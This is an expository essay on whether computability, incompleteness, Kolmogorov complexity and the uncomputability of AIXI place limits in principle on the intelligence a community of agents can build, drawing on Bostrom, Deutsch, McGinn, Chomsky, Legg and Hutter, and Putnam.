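# Limits in principle on the intelligence that a community of agents can produce

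## What the question asks and the theory it needs

A group can often do what none of its members can do alone. Research fields, companies and networks of cooperating programs divide their work, keep records, correct mistakes and bring in new members, and their abilities tend to grow over time. It is an open question whether theory puts an upper bound on that growth. Since the 1930s, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists have proved that many tasks are impossible for any procedure. Several of these results seem to apply to any group of agents that tries to produce a greater intelligence, however long the group works. It is hard to determine which results do apply and how much they rule out.

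"Community" here means a set of agents, normally finite, that can exchange messages, divide work and build further agents. A community is closed if it receives no data, answers or randomness from outside. A ceiling is a level that a community cannot pass under stated assumptions, whatever its effort. The question concerns both degrees and forms of intelligence. A form is a kind of cognitive ability, and adding speed or copies to an existing kind does not produce a new form.

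### Groups as the yardstick for superintelligence

Some recent definitions of superintelligence compare a system with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines "ASI" (artificial general superintelligence) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. In the report's example, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a similar threshold, above collective human expertise.

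Without the restriction to 2010, as Genewein and colleagues point out, humans could reach the ASI level on any task by first building an ASI and then letting it do the work. The restriction rules this out for the purposes of the definition, but the possibility is central to the question of ceilings. If a community may build whatever it is able to build, it can achieve whatever the best agent it can ever produce could achieve.

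Genewein and colleagues also count groups among their four pathways to ASI. The other three are more computing power, larger models and more data; new algorithmic paradigms; and recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to produce a more capable one. In the group pathway, AGI-level systems coordinate so closely that the collective itself acts as an agent. They do not claim to know how far this pathway leads. They suggest that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity of their specialists, and how much a collective of near-identical language models would gain remains an open research question. They place AGI and ASI on one continuum, which ends in an uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI.

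### Building, discovering and becoming

A community that builds an agent works from a design and understands, at least in outline, how that design will work. A community can also discover an agent without that understanding, by generating candidates and keeping the ones that pass a test. Biological evolution works this way, and so, loosely, does the training of a neural network, since no engineer chooses its millions of numerical settings by hand. A community can itself become a more capable agent when its members organize themselves so that the whole has an ability no member has. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a modern research institution, which can take on interdisciplinary problems too hard for any single polymath.

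These activities face different obstacles. Builders need enough knowledge to specify the design. Searchers need a test that separates good candidates from bad ones, and enough time for a good one to turn up. Members who want to become more capable as a group need messages and a division of labour that together produce the new ability, even if no individual member changes. An argument against one activity may therefore not apply to the others. For example, a proof that no engineer can design a mind better than the engineer's own would not apply to evolution, which produced human minds without designing anything.

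### Four things that "limit" can mean

Claims about the limits of intelligence often run together four quite different situations.

- **Impossible.** No agent of the kind in question exists, for any community and at any price. The halting problem, explained below, is the standard example of a task that no program can perform.
- **Out of reach.** Such an agent is possible, but nothing that this community does will lead to it. Take a community that changes its members only in small steps and keeps a change only if performance rises at once. It may get stuck at a design that no small step improves, although a better design lies further off.
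- **Unrecognizable.** The community can produce the agent but cannot tell that it has done so. Imagine a thousand programs that give a thousand different answers to a question nobody can check. The correct program may well be among them, and its owners have no way to pick it out.
- **Unaffordable.** The agent is possible, a route to it exists and the community would recognize it, but the route costs more than the community has. Chess is a finite game, so a program that plays it perfectly exists, and any programmer can describe one: follow every line of play to its end. No existing computer comes anywhere near finishing that job.

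The difference matters because evidence about one situation is weak evidence about the others. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) deals with outright impossibility. It defines the set of all superintelligent Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a program) and considers whether a superintelligent machine is possible at all. Its answer, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is "almost surely". This answer is presumed, not proved. In the absence of some deeper obstacle, it is natural to suppose that algorithms with general intelligence exist, and it would then be odd if even the most optimized of them could not exceed the human level. That argument is reasonable, but it supports only the conclusion that the set has members. Whether a given community could reach one of them, recognize it or pay for it remains open.

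### What "in principle" excludes

A limit holds in principle if it would remain after every shortage was removed. Genewein and colleagues give two lists that show the contrast. One contains practical bottlenecks: high-quality training data may run out, investment and energy supply may not grow fast enough, research may get harder as a field matures, and governments may deliberately slow progress. They pair each bottleneck with factors that could counteract it. For the growing difficulty of research, they cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips. They reply that if the researchers were programs, an operator could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. Enough hardware would therefore remove this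 obstacle, at least for the part of research that consists of thinking, though experiments would still take time.

The other list, which gives no remedies, includes the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that physical experiments take, the finite precision of measurement, the amount of computation that hard problems require, and the logical limits on what anyone can compute or prove. Genewein and colleagues write that it is not easy to tell from such limits whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as curing ageing or simulating a full human brain. Limits on how efficiently a problem can be solved often concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of a given size, and approximate methods may do well on the instances that people meet in practice.

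Even a limit in principle depends on premises. A theorem about programs limits agents only if programs can do everything that agents can do. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call this a widely accepted conjecture and mention a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics. Limits drawn from physics assume the known laws of physics. Premises can also determine whether a missing resource creates a practical limit or a limit in principle. A laboratory that lacks data because collection is expensive has a practical problem, but a closed community lacks outside data by definition, so whatever it cannot do for that reason, it cannot do in principle.

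### Programs and the universal machine

Any proof that no procedure can do something needs an exact definition of a procedure. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives the one in general use. Alan Turing started with a person calculating on paper and reduced the activity to its basic elements. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time, and its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. The logician Alonzo Church named these devices "Turing machines" in a 1937 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

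Turing's first example is a machine with four states that prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end. In the first state, it prints 0 and moves right. In the second, it moves right again, leaving a blank square for rough notes. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth, it moves right again and returns to the first state. A four-line table describes the machine completely. Turing showed how to convert any such table into a string of letters, and that string into a whole number. For this machine, the number has 47 digits and begins 31332531.

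Because a machine's table is a string of symbols, one machine can take the table of another as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which computes the same sequence as any machine whose description is written on its tape. Modern computers work on the same principle, which is why one device can run any software that fits into its memory. It follows that a community of agents that are programs can run a new kind of mind without a new kind of hardware, if it has the right program, a large enough computer and enough time.

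The numbering also makes it possible to find programs by counting. A clerk who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and decodes each number, will eventually write down every program, including a superintelligent one if one exists. So a community with unlimited time, even a community of one, can write down a program for any computable form of intelligence. The clerk would still have to recognize the right program, and reaching it would take a long time. At a billion numbers a second, counting from 1 to Turing's 47-digit number would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> years, and the machine it encodes only alternates two digits.

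Turing's definition, Church's and one by Kurt Gödel looked very different but turned out to be equivalent. That agreement is a large part of why most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can do every calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. The thesis connects an informal idea with a formal one, so nobody can prove it the way one proves a theorem.

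### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether that program will finish on that input. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so running the halting test on it would settle the conjecture.

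No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. If such a test, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as input. D would run H to find out whether P halts when given its own text, then loop forever if H outputs yes and stop if H outputs no. When given its own text, D would therefore loop forever if H outputs that D halts, and stop if H outputs that it doesn't. H would be wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

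This is called a diagonal argument because it applies each program to its own description. In a table with programs down the side and their descriptions along the top, these cases lie on the diagonal. In Turing's own terms, the result is that no general process can determine from a machine's description number whether the machine will go on printing digits forever.

The theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether it halts. Each particular program still has a correct answer, and some program trivially prints it, because either "print yes" or "print no" is right. If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. Waiting cannot show that a program will never halt, since one that has run for a million years may still stop the next day, and no other method can reliably show this for every program that runs forever.

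### Oracles

An oracle is an outside source of answers that a program can consult instead of computing them. A telephone directory is a simple example, where the program looks up a number it could not derive. Theorists are more interested in oracles for questions that no program can settle. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program could resolve Goldbach's conjecture by asking whether the search program described above ever halts.

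A halting oracle does not remove the difficulty, because the diagonal argument still holds when H and D can also consult the oracle. No program with access to the oracle can decide halting for all programs with the same access. A stronger oracle could, but the same problem would then arise for programs that use the stronger oracle. Whether anything in nature could serve as such an oracle is a separate question, but the concept lets us state exactly what a community would gain from outside help, which a closed community does not have.

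### Formal theories and Gödel's theorems

Proof has limits similar to those of computation. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a mechanical procedure can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a program can decide every statement in it. The elementary theory of Euclidean geometry is also complete.

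With both addition and multiplication, completeness is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the two results that Gödel established, in modern form, roughly as follows:

- **First incompleteness theorem.** If a formal theory is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then its language contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.
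- **Second incompleteness theorem.** A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The first theorem concerns derivability in one particular theory, so it does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, as is commonly thought. Any statement that one theory leaves undecided is provable in some other theory, if only because that theory takes it as an axiom. Similarly, a mathematician may have a convincing argument that a theory is consistent, as long as the argument uses something from outside the theory. Adding an undecided statement as an axiom does not complete the theory, because the enlarged theory, if it is still consistent, has undecided statements of its own. The same is true of every further consistent extension whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognize.

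The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, but there are truths about whole numbers that they do not prove. To prove those truths, mathematicians would have to go beyond the methods they now regard as unproblematic. A community that reasons only from fixed axioms is therefore limited to what those axioms can prove. A community that may adopt new axioms can overcome any particular gap, but it needs a reason to trust the new axioms, and the old ones may not provide it.

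### Kolmogorov complexity

The last tool is Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million digits that alternates 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because the instruction "print 01 five hundred thousand times" produces it. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would shorten the program, which must contain the record more or less as it stands. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the same for every object, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length.

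Most strings are like the coin tosses, which we can prove by counting. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n binary digits. Fewer than 2<sup>n−9</sup> binary programs are at least ten digits shorter than that, and each program prints at most one string. So for any n, fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by ten or more digits, however skilled the programmer.

Complexity in this sense is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate it for any string. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that, by the definition of complexity, no program that short can print. A community that finds a short description of its data can run it to confirm that it reproduces the data, but it has no general method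 for finding out whether a shorter one exists.

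## Do minds differ in kind, or only in speed and size?

A community with a universal machine, enough memory and enough time can run any mind that is a program, so it is hard to see how minds could differ except in speed and memory. Yet a chimpanzee given a thousand years would probably not work out trigonometry, and lack of speed seems a poor explanation. Whether anything could stand above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees is disputed. If minds differ only in speed and size, a community that keeps adding hardware and members can reach every form of intelligence, but if they also differ in kind, it could grow forever and still lack some.

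### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). One form, a speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

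A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with today's communication technology and a million times as many people. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Collectives do best at tasks with parts that members can solve in parallel and check separately, such as designing a spacecraft.

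Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that this idea is murky, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the biggest problem with his whole argument is its treatment of what intelligence is. Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them has complex language or makes long-term plans. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers do both. Bostrom infers that much of the human advantage comes from specific features of the human brain. People with congenital amusia cannot recognize simple tunes but are otherwise normal, which is further evidence that some abilities need their own circuitry. There may therefore be talents that no human has but that a mind with no more computing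 power than a human brain could have.

These cases show that architecture matters when speed and size stay the same, but not that more speed and size could never make up for a difference in architecture. A person with amusia could name a tune correctly, though very slowly, by measuring the frequency of each note and looking up the sequence in a table. Bostrom notes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine and so, with unlimited paper and time, compute anything computable. He adds that, for all practical purposes, the same person could not develop general relativity independently. Following a program that somebody else supplies is very different from devising it, and much of the dispute about kinds of mind depends on which of the two a writer means.

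The distinction between speed and numbers is also weak. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, contains an argument that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, because it doesn't have to divide the task and loses less to communication. Groups often benefit from their members' different approaches, but a single fast mind could use different approaches at different times. This reply assumes that one mind can adopt all of the members' approaches, which is the point at issue if some minds are incapable of some ways of thinking.

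A larger population alone may also achieve less than MegaEarth suggests. In the comments on the post, one reader reported, from four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed poor organization. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that each publishable experiment in that field had been far harder than the one before. The first reader had not put the data online, and both explanations fit the reported decline, so the exchange supports little more than a warning against assuming that advances increase in proportion to the number of scientists.

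### Could each form build the others?

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can solve by itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it can achieve by first building something else. He thinks the three forms differ in direct reach, perhaps with no definite order among them. He claims their indirect reach is equal, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others.

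The inference is easy to make exact. Let R(A) be the set of problems that A can solve either by itself or through anything it builds, anything its creations build, and so on. If A can build B, then R(A) contains everything in R(B), since A can build B and hand over the problem. If B can also build A, the two sets are equal. The logic is sound, and the conclusion is as good as these premises:

- All three forms are possible.
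- A system of any one form knows enough, or can learn enough, to build each of the others.
- Nothing stops it before it finishes.
- Whatever its creations solve counts as within its own reach.

The safest assumption is that speed superintelligence is possible. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals along at no more than 120 metres a second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles a second and communicate at the speed of light. A collective superintelligence needs only enough members and a good way to organize them. The main reason to think a higher quality of mind is possible is the comparison with animals. If no higher quality exists, the claim of equal reach would still hold for speed and numbers, but it would lose most of its interest.

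The premise about building is the weakest. A quality superintelligence could presumably acquire faster hardware and copy itself, but it is much less clear that a fast mind or a large group could build a mind of higher quality. Bostrom says a loose collective might fail at problems that have many interdependent parts and no separately verifiable intermediate steps, and that may require new ways of representing the world that are too deep for present humans to discover. Designing a better kind of mind could easily be such a problem. Bostrom makes an exception for a collective that first amplifies its own intelligence, but this assumes that the collective can work out how to do that.

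Evolution gives the best reason to think that the problem is solvable. It led from ancestors without language to human minds, so at least one large step up in quality was possible without a designer. This does not show that another step is possible from the current human level, or that one is possible from every starting point.

The premise that nothing stops the builder is mostly an idealization. The phrase "in time" excludes cases where a community collapses, loses interest or runs out of energy. The rule for counting achievements is a bigger problem. If a system gets credit for everything that descends from it, the first bacteria had the same indirect reach as modern physics. Bostrom avoids this by referring to technology that a system develops, but on that reading evolution is no longer an example of one form building another. Deliberate search avoids both problems, because people who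 breed programs, test them and keep the best are developing a technology even if they do not understand the result.

Bostrom puts present human intelligence in the same class as the three forms only by supposing that humans will eventually be able to create one of them. The three forms could also have equal reach and still share a limit, as they do with the halting problem, which none of them can solve.

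### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that a higher quality of mind is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. An explanation that one can adjust to fit any result explains nothing. In *David Deutsch's worldview*, Gervet notes the practical corollary that universal explainers are also universal constructors, able to make any transformation that the laws of nature allow. On this view, an alien or artificial mind could surpass a human one only in speed and memory.

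Deutsch connects this with the theory of computation in *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), an interview with the podcast host Naval. He says visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory, but their computers could not compute anything that ours cannot, unless our best physics is wrong. He adds that people fail to grasp the universality of explanation because they have not even grasped the universality of computation.

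Being a universal computer and being a universal explainer are separate properties. Universality of computation concerns what a machine can run if given the right program, not which programs it already has or will ever come up with. A laptop is a universal machine, apart from its finite memory, but it can't explain anything without software. If people are universal explainers, it must be because of the particular program, or something like a program, that their brains run. The claim that this program can arrive at every explanation needs its own argument.

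Deutsch's own examples illustrate the gap. He recalls a lecture on robots that learned to walk by an evolutionary method, sometimes in ways their makers had not foreseen. He realized that the robots would never do anything further unless a graduate student thought of it. He told Naval that simulated organisms improve for a while and then stop, whereas real evolution continues with no visible end. The simulations run on universal computers, so they must lack something other than computational universality.

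The book also responds to a suggestion by the astrophysicist Martin Rees that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did for centuries. If the supposed limit is of some other kind, he thinks the suggestion amounts to saying that the world is inexplicable, which he considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

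The point about speed and memory is convincing, but the charge of supernaturalism is not, because one kind of mind may be able to explain what another cannot. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* observes that chimpanzees will never understand trigonometry, and nobody thinks trigonometry is supernatural. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees do not explain at all, and that a creature either has the full ability to explain or lacks it. Computation offers a precedent for such an all-or-nothing ability, since some very simple machines are already universal, and more elaborate machines cannot compute anything that they can't.

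For computation, however, Turing constructed a universal machine, and anyone can check that it works. A comparable result for explanation would need an exact definition of an explanation and a proof that a human mind, with enough time and memory, can reach every one. Nobody has either. Deutsch agreed with Brett Hall, the other interviewer, that there is a mystery about what a person is and how a person creates knowledge. The universality of human explanation is therefore a conjecture. In its favour, no one has produced a clear example of something explicable that humans cannot grasp, though we would have trouble recognizing one.

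### Concepts a mind cannot form

The opposing tradition starts from the limits of particular minds. The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat and answered that a human cannot know. According to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Colin McGinn went further and argued that human brains can never understand human consciousness, because the range of our perception closes our minds to the concepts we would need. McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Closure is relative to the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp a property that a rat cannot.

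McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that some natural property of the brain links it to experience, but that we cannot grasp this property. We know experiences only through introspection and the brain only through perception, and the concepts we form in either way cannot capture the link. Another kind of mind might find it simple. On this account, a fact can be beyond our understanding without being miraculous, a possibility that Deutsch's dichotomy leaves out.

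The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar position from the study of language. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. His standard example is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky reasons that the restrictions that give a mind its abilities also limit it. A child learns a language quickly from little evidence because it considers only certain kinds of grammar, but the same restriction would make it miss other kinds. If humans also have an inborn capacity for forming scientific theories, some true theories may lie outside it.

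Both arguments depend on the premise that a mind's ways of forming concepts are fixed. That is plausible for a single rat, but people have changed theirs with writing, algebra and instruments. Physicists now reason about spaces of many dimensions that nobody can perceive or picture, which is evidence against any close tie between concepts and perception. These extensions do not refute closure itself, because they might all fall within a wider limit that we cannot see.

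In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes the unknowable from the inconceivable. We may never learn what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but we can ask, whereas a single-celled paramecium cannot conceive of a question at all. In the excerpt that the Santa Fe Institute published, Wolpert writes that his dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that the can containing its food is made of processed rock. He considers human language severely limited and asks whether mathematics, which people write in finite strings of symbols, has inherited its limits.

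The restriction to finite strings limits what people can build less than it may seem to, because every program is itself a finite string. If an inconceivable mind is computable, people could write down its program, even if no reader could understand it. The restriction would exclude only a mind that no program can reproduce. Wolpert also considers groups that merge into larger minds, and successors that humans design and can then question about what humans cannot conceive. Either would allow a community to exceed a limit that applies to its individual members.

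McGinn makes a similar concession in *Limits of Intelligence*. He holds that no amount of clever thinking would reveal what it is like to be a bat, but grants that someone could find out by acquiring experiences of echolocation. This kind of limit need not be permanent for a community that can alter its members or build new ones.

In the same essay, McGinn makes a quite different argument, that no mind could surpass ours by a huge margin. He compares reality with checkers, where a player who has mastered the game cannot improve, and guesses that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the end. He and Deutsch both deny that a mind could far surpass ours, although Deutsch thinks the growth of knowledge has no end. Arithmetic is a problem for the comparison with checkers, because Gödel's first theorem implies that mastering the rules does not exhaust the subject. Even if the number of truths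 were finite, minds could still differ greatly in which ones they could find.

### Running a mind nobody understands

Suppose a community of clerks has a long program on paper that specifies a mind, M, with a kind of cognitive ability that none of the clerks could have conceived. They carry out the program by hand, one step at a time, and pass slips of paper to one another. If a second of M's thought takes 10<sup>18</sup> steps, and ten billion clerks each perform one step a second with no wasted effort, that second takes them about three years. Eventually, M answers questions that the clerks could not have answered.

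The case resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese characters and gives sensible replies without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics answered that the whole system understands, not the man. This dispute matters little for cognitive ability, because if M's program finds proofs, the clerks who run it end up with real proofs. Their success does not settle whether M has experiences.

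So the community has produced the ability, although no clerk has acquired it. If a community includes the agents that it builds, M is now a member, and the community can do whatever M can do. In Bostrom's terms, the clerks' direct reach is unchanged, but their indirect reach now includes M's. By his definition, M is not yet a quality superintelligence, because it thinks far more slowly than a human, but moving the same program to a fast computer would require no new insight into how it works.

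Deutsch would dispute this description of the case. If M creates explanations, it is a person in his sense, of the same kind as the clerks, and they could learn everything it understands. The clerks can partly test this by asking M to teach them. If they come to follow its explanations of a subject, that subject was never closed to them, and M was only ahead. If they fail for a century, a defender of closure will take this as evidence, but Deutsch can say that they need more time or memory, so no finite period of failure would settle the dispute.

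For McGinn and Chomsky, M's answers may leave the clerks with no more understanding than they had before. A trainer could guide a rat through the prime-numbered maze by lighting a lamp at each correct turn, and the rat would reach the food without any concept of a prime number. The clerks could likewise build a bridge that M designed, and see that it stands, without understanding the principle behind it.

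Cognitive closure therefore limits what a community can understand. Whether it also limits what the community can build depends on how the clerks got the program. If someone gave it to them, or they scanned an existing creature's brain, the essential information came from outside, and a closed community has no such source. They could have found it by going through all possible programs, but only with an absurd amount of time and some way to recognize the right one. They could also have built a mind slightly beyond their own, which then built another, and so on. In that case, M may be inconceivable to the first generation even though each builder understood the next design. This works only if each step is small enough for its builder to manage.

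A search with tests needs no such understanding, but the clerks have to write the tests in terms they already have. They can reward a program for predicting the weather or winning a game, but not directly for a talent that matters only for questions they are unable to ask. Such a talent could still arise as a by-product of something they do reward. Natural selection favoured human brains for reasons other than skill at number theory, yet they turned out to be capable of it.

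## Is there a most intelligent possible agent?

A community that kept building better agents could improve no further if it ever built the best possible one. Whether a best one exists depends on how we rank agents. One agent may be better at chess and another at predicting the weather, so a ranking has to combine performance at very different tasks into one number. Under the Legg-Hutter score, the best-developed proposal for doing this, a most intelligent agent exists as a mathematical object, but no program can be that agent.

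### How the score works

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

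The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action, or into a probability for each action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description.
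- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

The sum therefore includes the agent's expected reward in every computable environment and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable.

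A toy version with three environments shows how the score works. The agent makes two presses, choosing a left or right button each time. Environments 1, 2 and 3 have complexities of one, two and three bits. Environment 1 gives a reward of ½ for each left press, Environment 2 gives ½ for each right press, and Environment 3 gives 1 if the second press differs from the first. The learner in the last row presses left first, then left again if it received a reward and right if it did not.

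| Agent | Environment 1 (weight ½) | Environment 2 (weight ¼) | Environment 3 (weight ⅛) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Learner | 1 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |

No agent can score more than ¾ in this small world. An agent must make its first press before it has any evidence, so it will miss a reward in either Environment 1 or Environment 2. The learner misses the reward in the environment with the smaller weight. It is therefore the most intelligent agent here, even though "always right" does better in Environment 2.

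A specialist ranks low when agents are scored across the full set of environments. Legg and Hutter's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A very simple program that records which action tends to earn a reward after each observation would outrank Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter are unsure where humans would rank, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

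### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the learner's strategy to every computable environment. It treats each environment as a hypothesis whose initial probability is its weight in the score, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then considers every possible course of future actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The score is an expected reward under the same weights, so no agent can score higher. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place therefore follows from the definition and is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence.

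Even AIXI scores less than 1 because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does. They also note that the lowest possible score is as hard to get as the highest, because inverting the rewards turns an agent that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Then an environment could run this program and compare its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and the full reward at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w greater than zero. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI receives no reward and gradually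 learns to expect none, until its expected reward falls below w. But a different action would bring the full reward if this environment is the real one, so that action has an expected reward of at least w. AIXI maximizes expected reward, so it would have to switch to a different action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices, and so no such program can exist.

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep printing provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any useful ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable. AIXI is not, at least for some choices of universal machine, under Hutter's original definition with an infinite future. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and confirming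 a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. The other is that the original definition counts only futures in which the environment never ends.

Leike and Hutter change the definition so that all rewards count, and accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable. If the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is certain to continue, a program can compute a near-optimal strategy outright. The extra difficulty therefore comes from having to learn which environment the agent is in. A community could run a program that keeps revising its choice at each step, and that choice would eventually come close to AIXI's in value, but the community would have no general way to know when to stop waiting and act.

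Programs can nevertheless score as close to AIXI as one likes. Rewards in the distant future contribute very little to the score, so an agent that copies AIXI's first k steps from a stored table and then acts arbitrarily scores almost as high as AIXI if k is large. Since no program reaches AIXI's score, every program is outscored by some other program, and there is no best computable agent.

Such tables are impractical. With four possible observations at each step, a table for 50 steps needs roughly 10<sup>30</sup> entries, and no general method computes them. Two agents with almost the same score might also differ completely in everything that a human scientist would call difficult, because an environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds at most 2<sup>−100</sup> to any agent's score.

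### Why every learning program has a blind spot

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a related conclusion in 1963 without a score. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to supply a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine and argued that no such machine can exist. In a simple form, the argument runs as follows:

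1. Take an endless row of objects, each either green or not green. A learning method examines the objects so far and computes the probability that the next one is green.
2. A universal method should be computable. In any row that a program can generate, it should also eventually give the true colour of the next object a probability above one half, every time.
3. For any computable method, build a row to defeat it. Run the method on the objects so far. If it gives green a probability of at least one half, make the next object not green. Otherwise, make it green.
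4. A program can generate this row, because it only has to run the method and do the opposite.
5. The method never gives the true colour a probability above one half, so it is not universal.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based, avoids this argument because its predictions are not computable. Giving up computability lets it predict very well. According to Leike and Hutter, if a predictor that knew the computable source of some data would make E errors, Solomonoff's would make at most about E plus a constant multiple of √E.

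Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's proposal avoids Putnam's objection in one respect but still fails in another. The Dutch research institute CWI summarizes his conclusion in *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, which reports that neither Solomonoff's definition nor any other can combine two conditions that a universal method must meet. A program with a halting oracle illustrates the difficulty. It can calculate Solomonoff's predictions to any desired accuracy and choose the less likely symbol each time. Solomonoff's method does hardly better than a coin toss on the resulting sequence. A stronger learner therefore also fails on some sequences, but they are harder ones.

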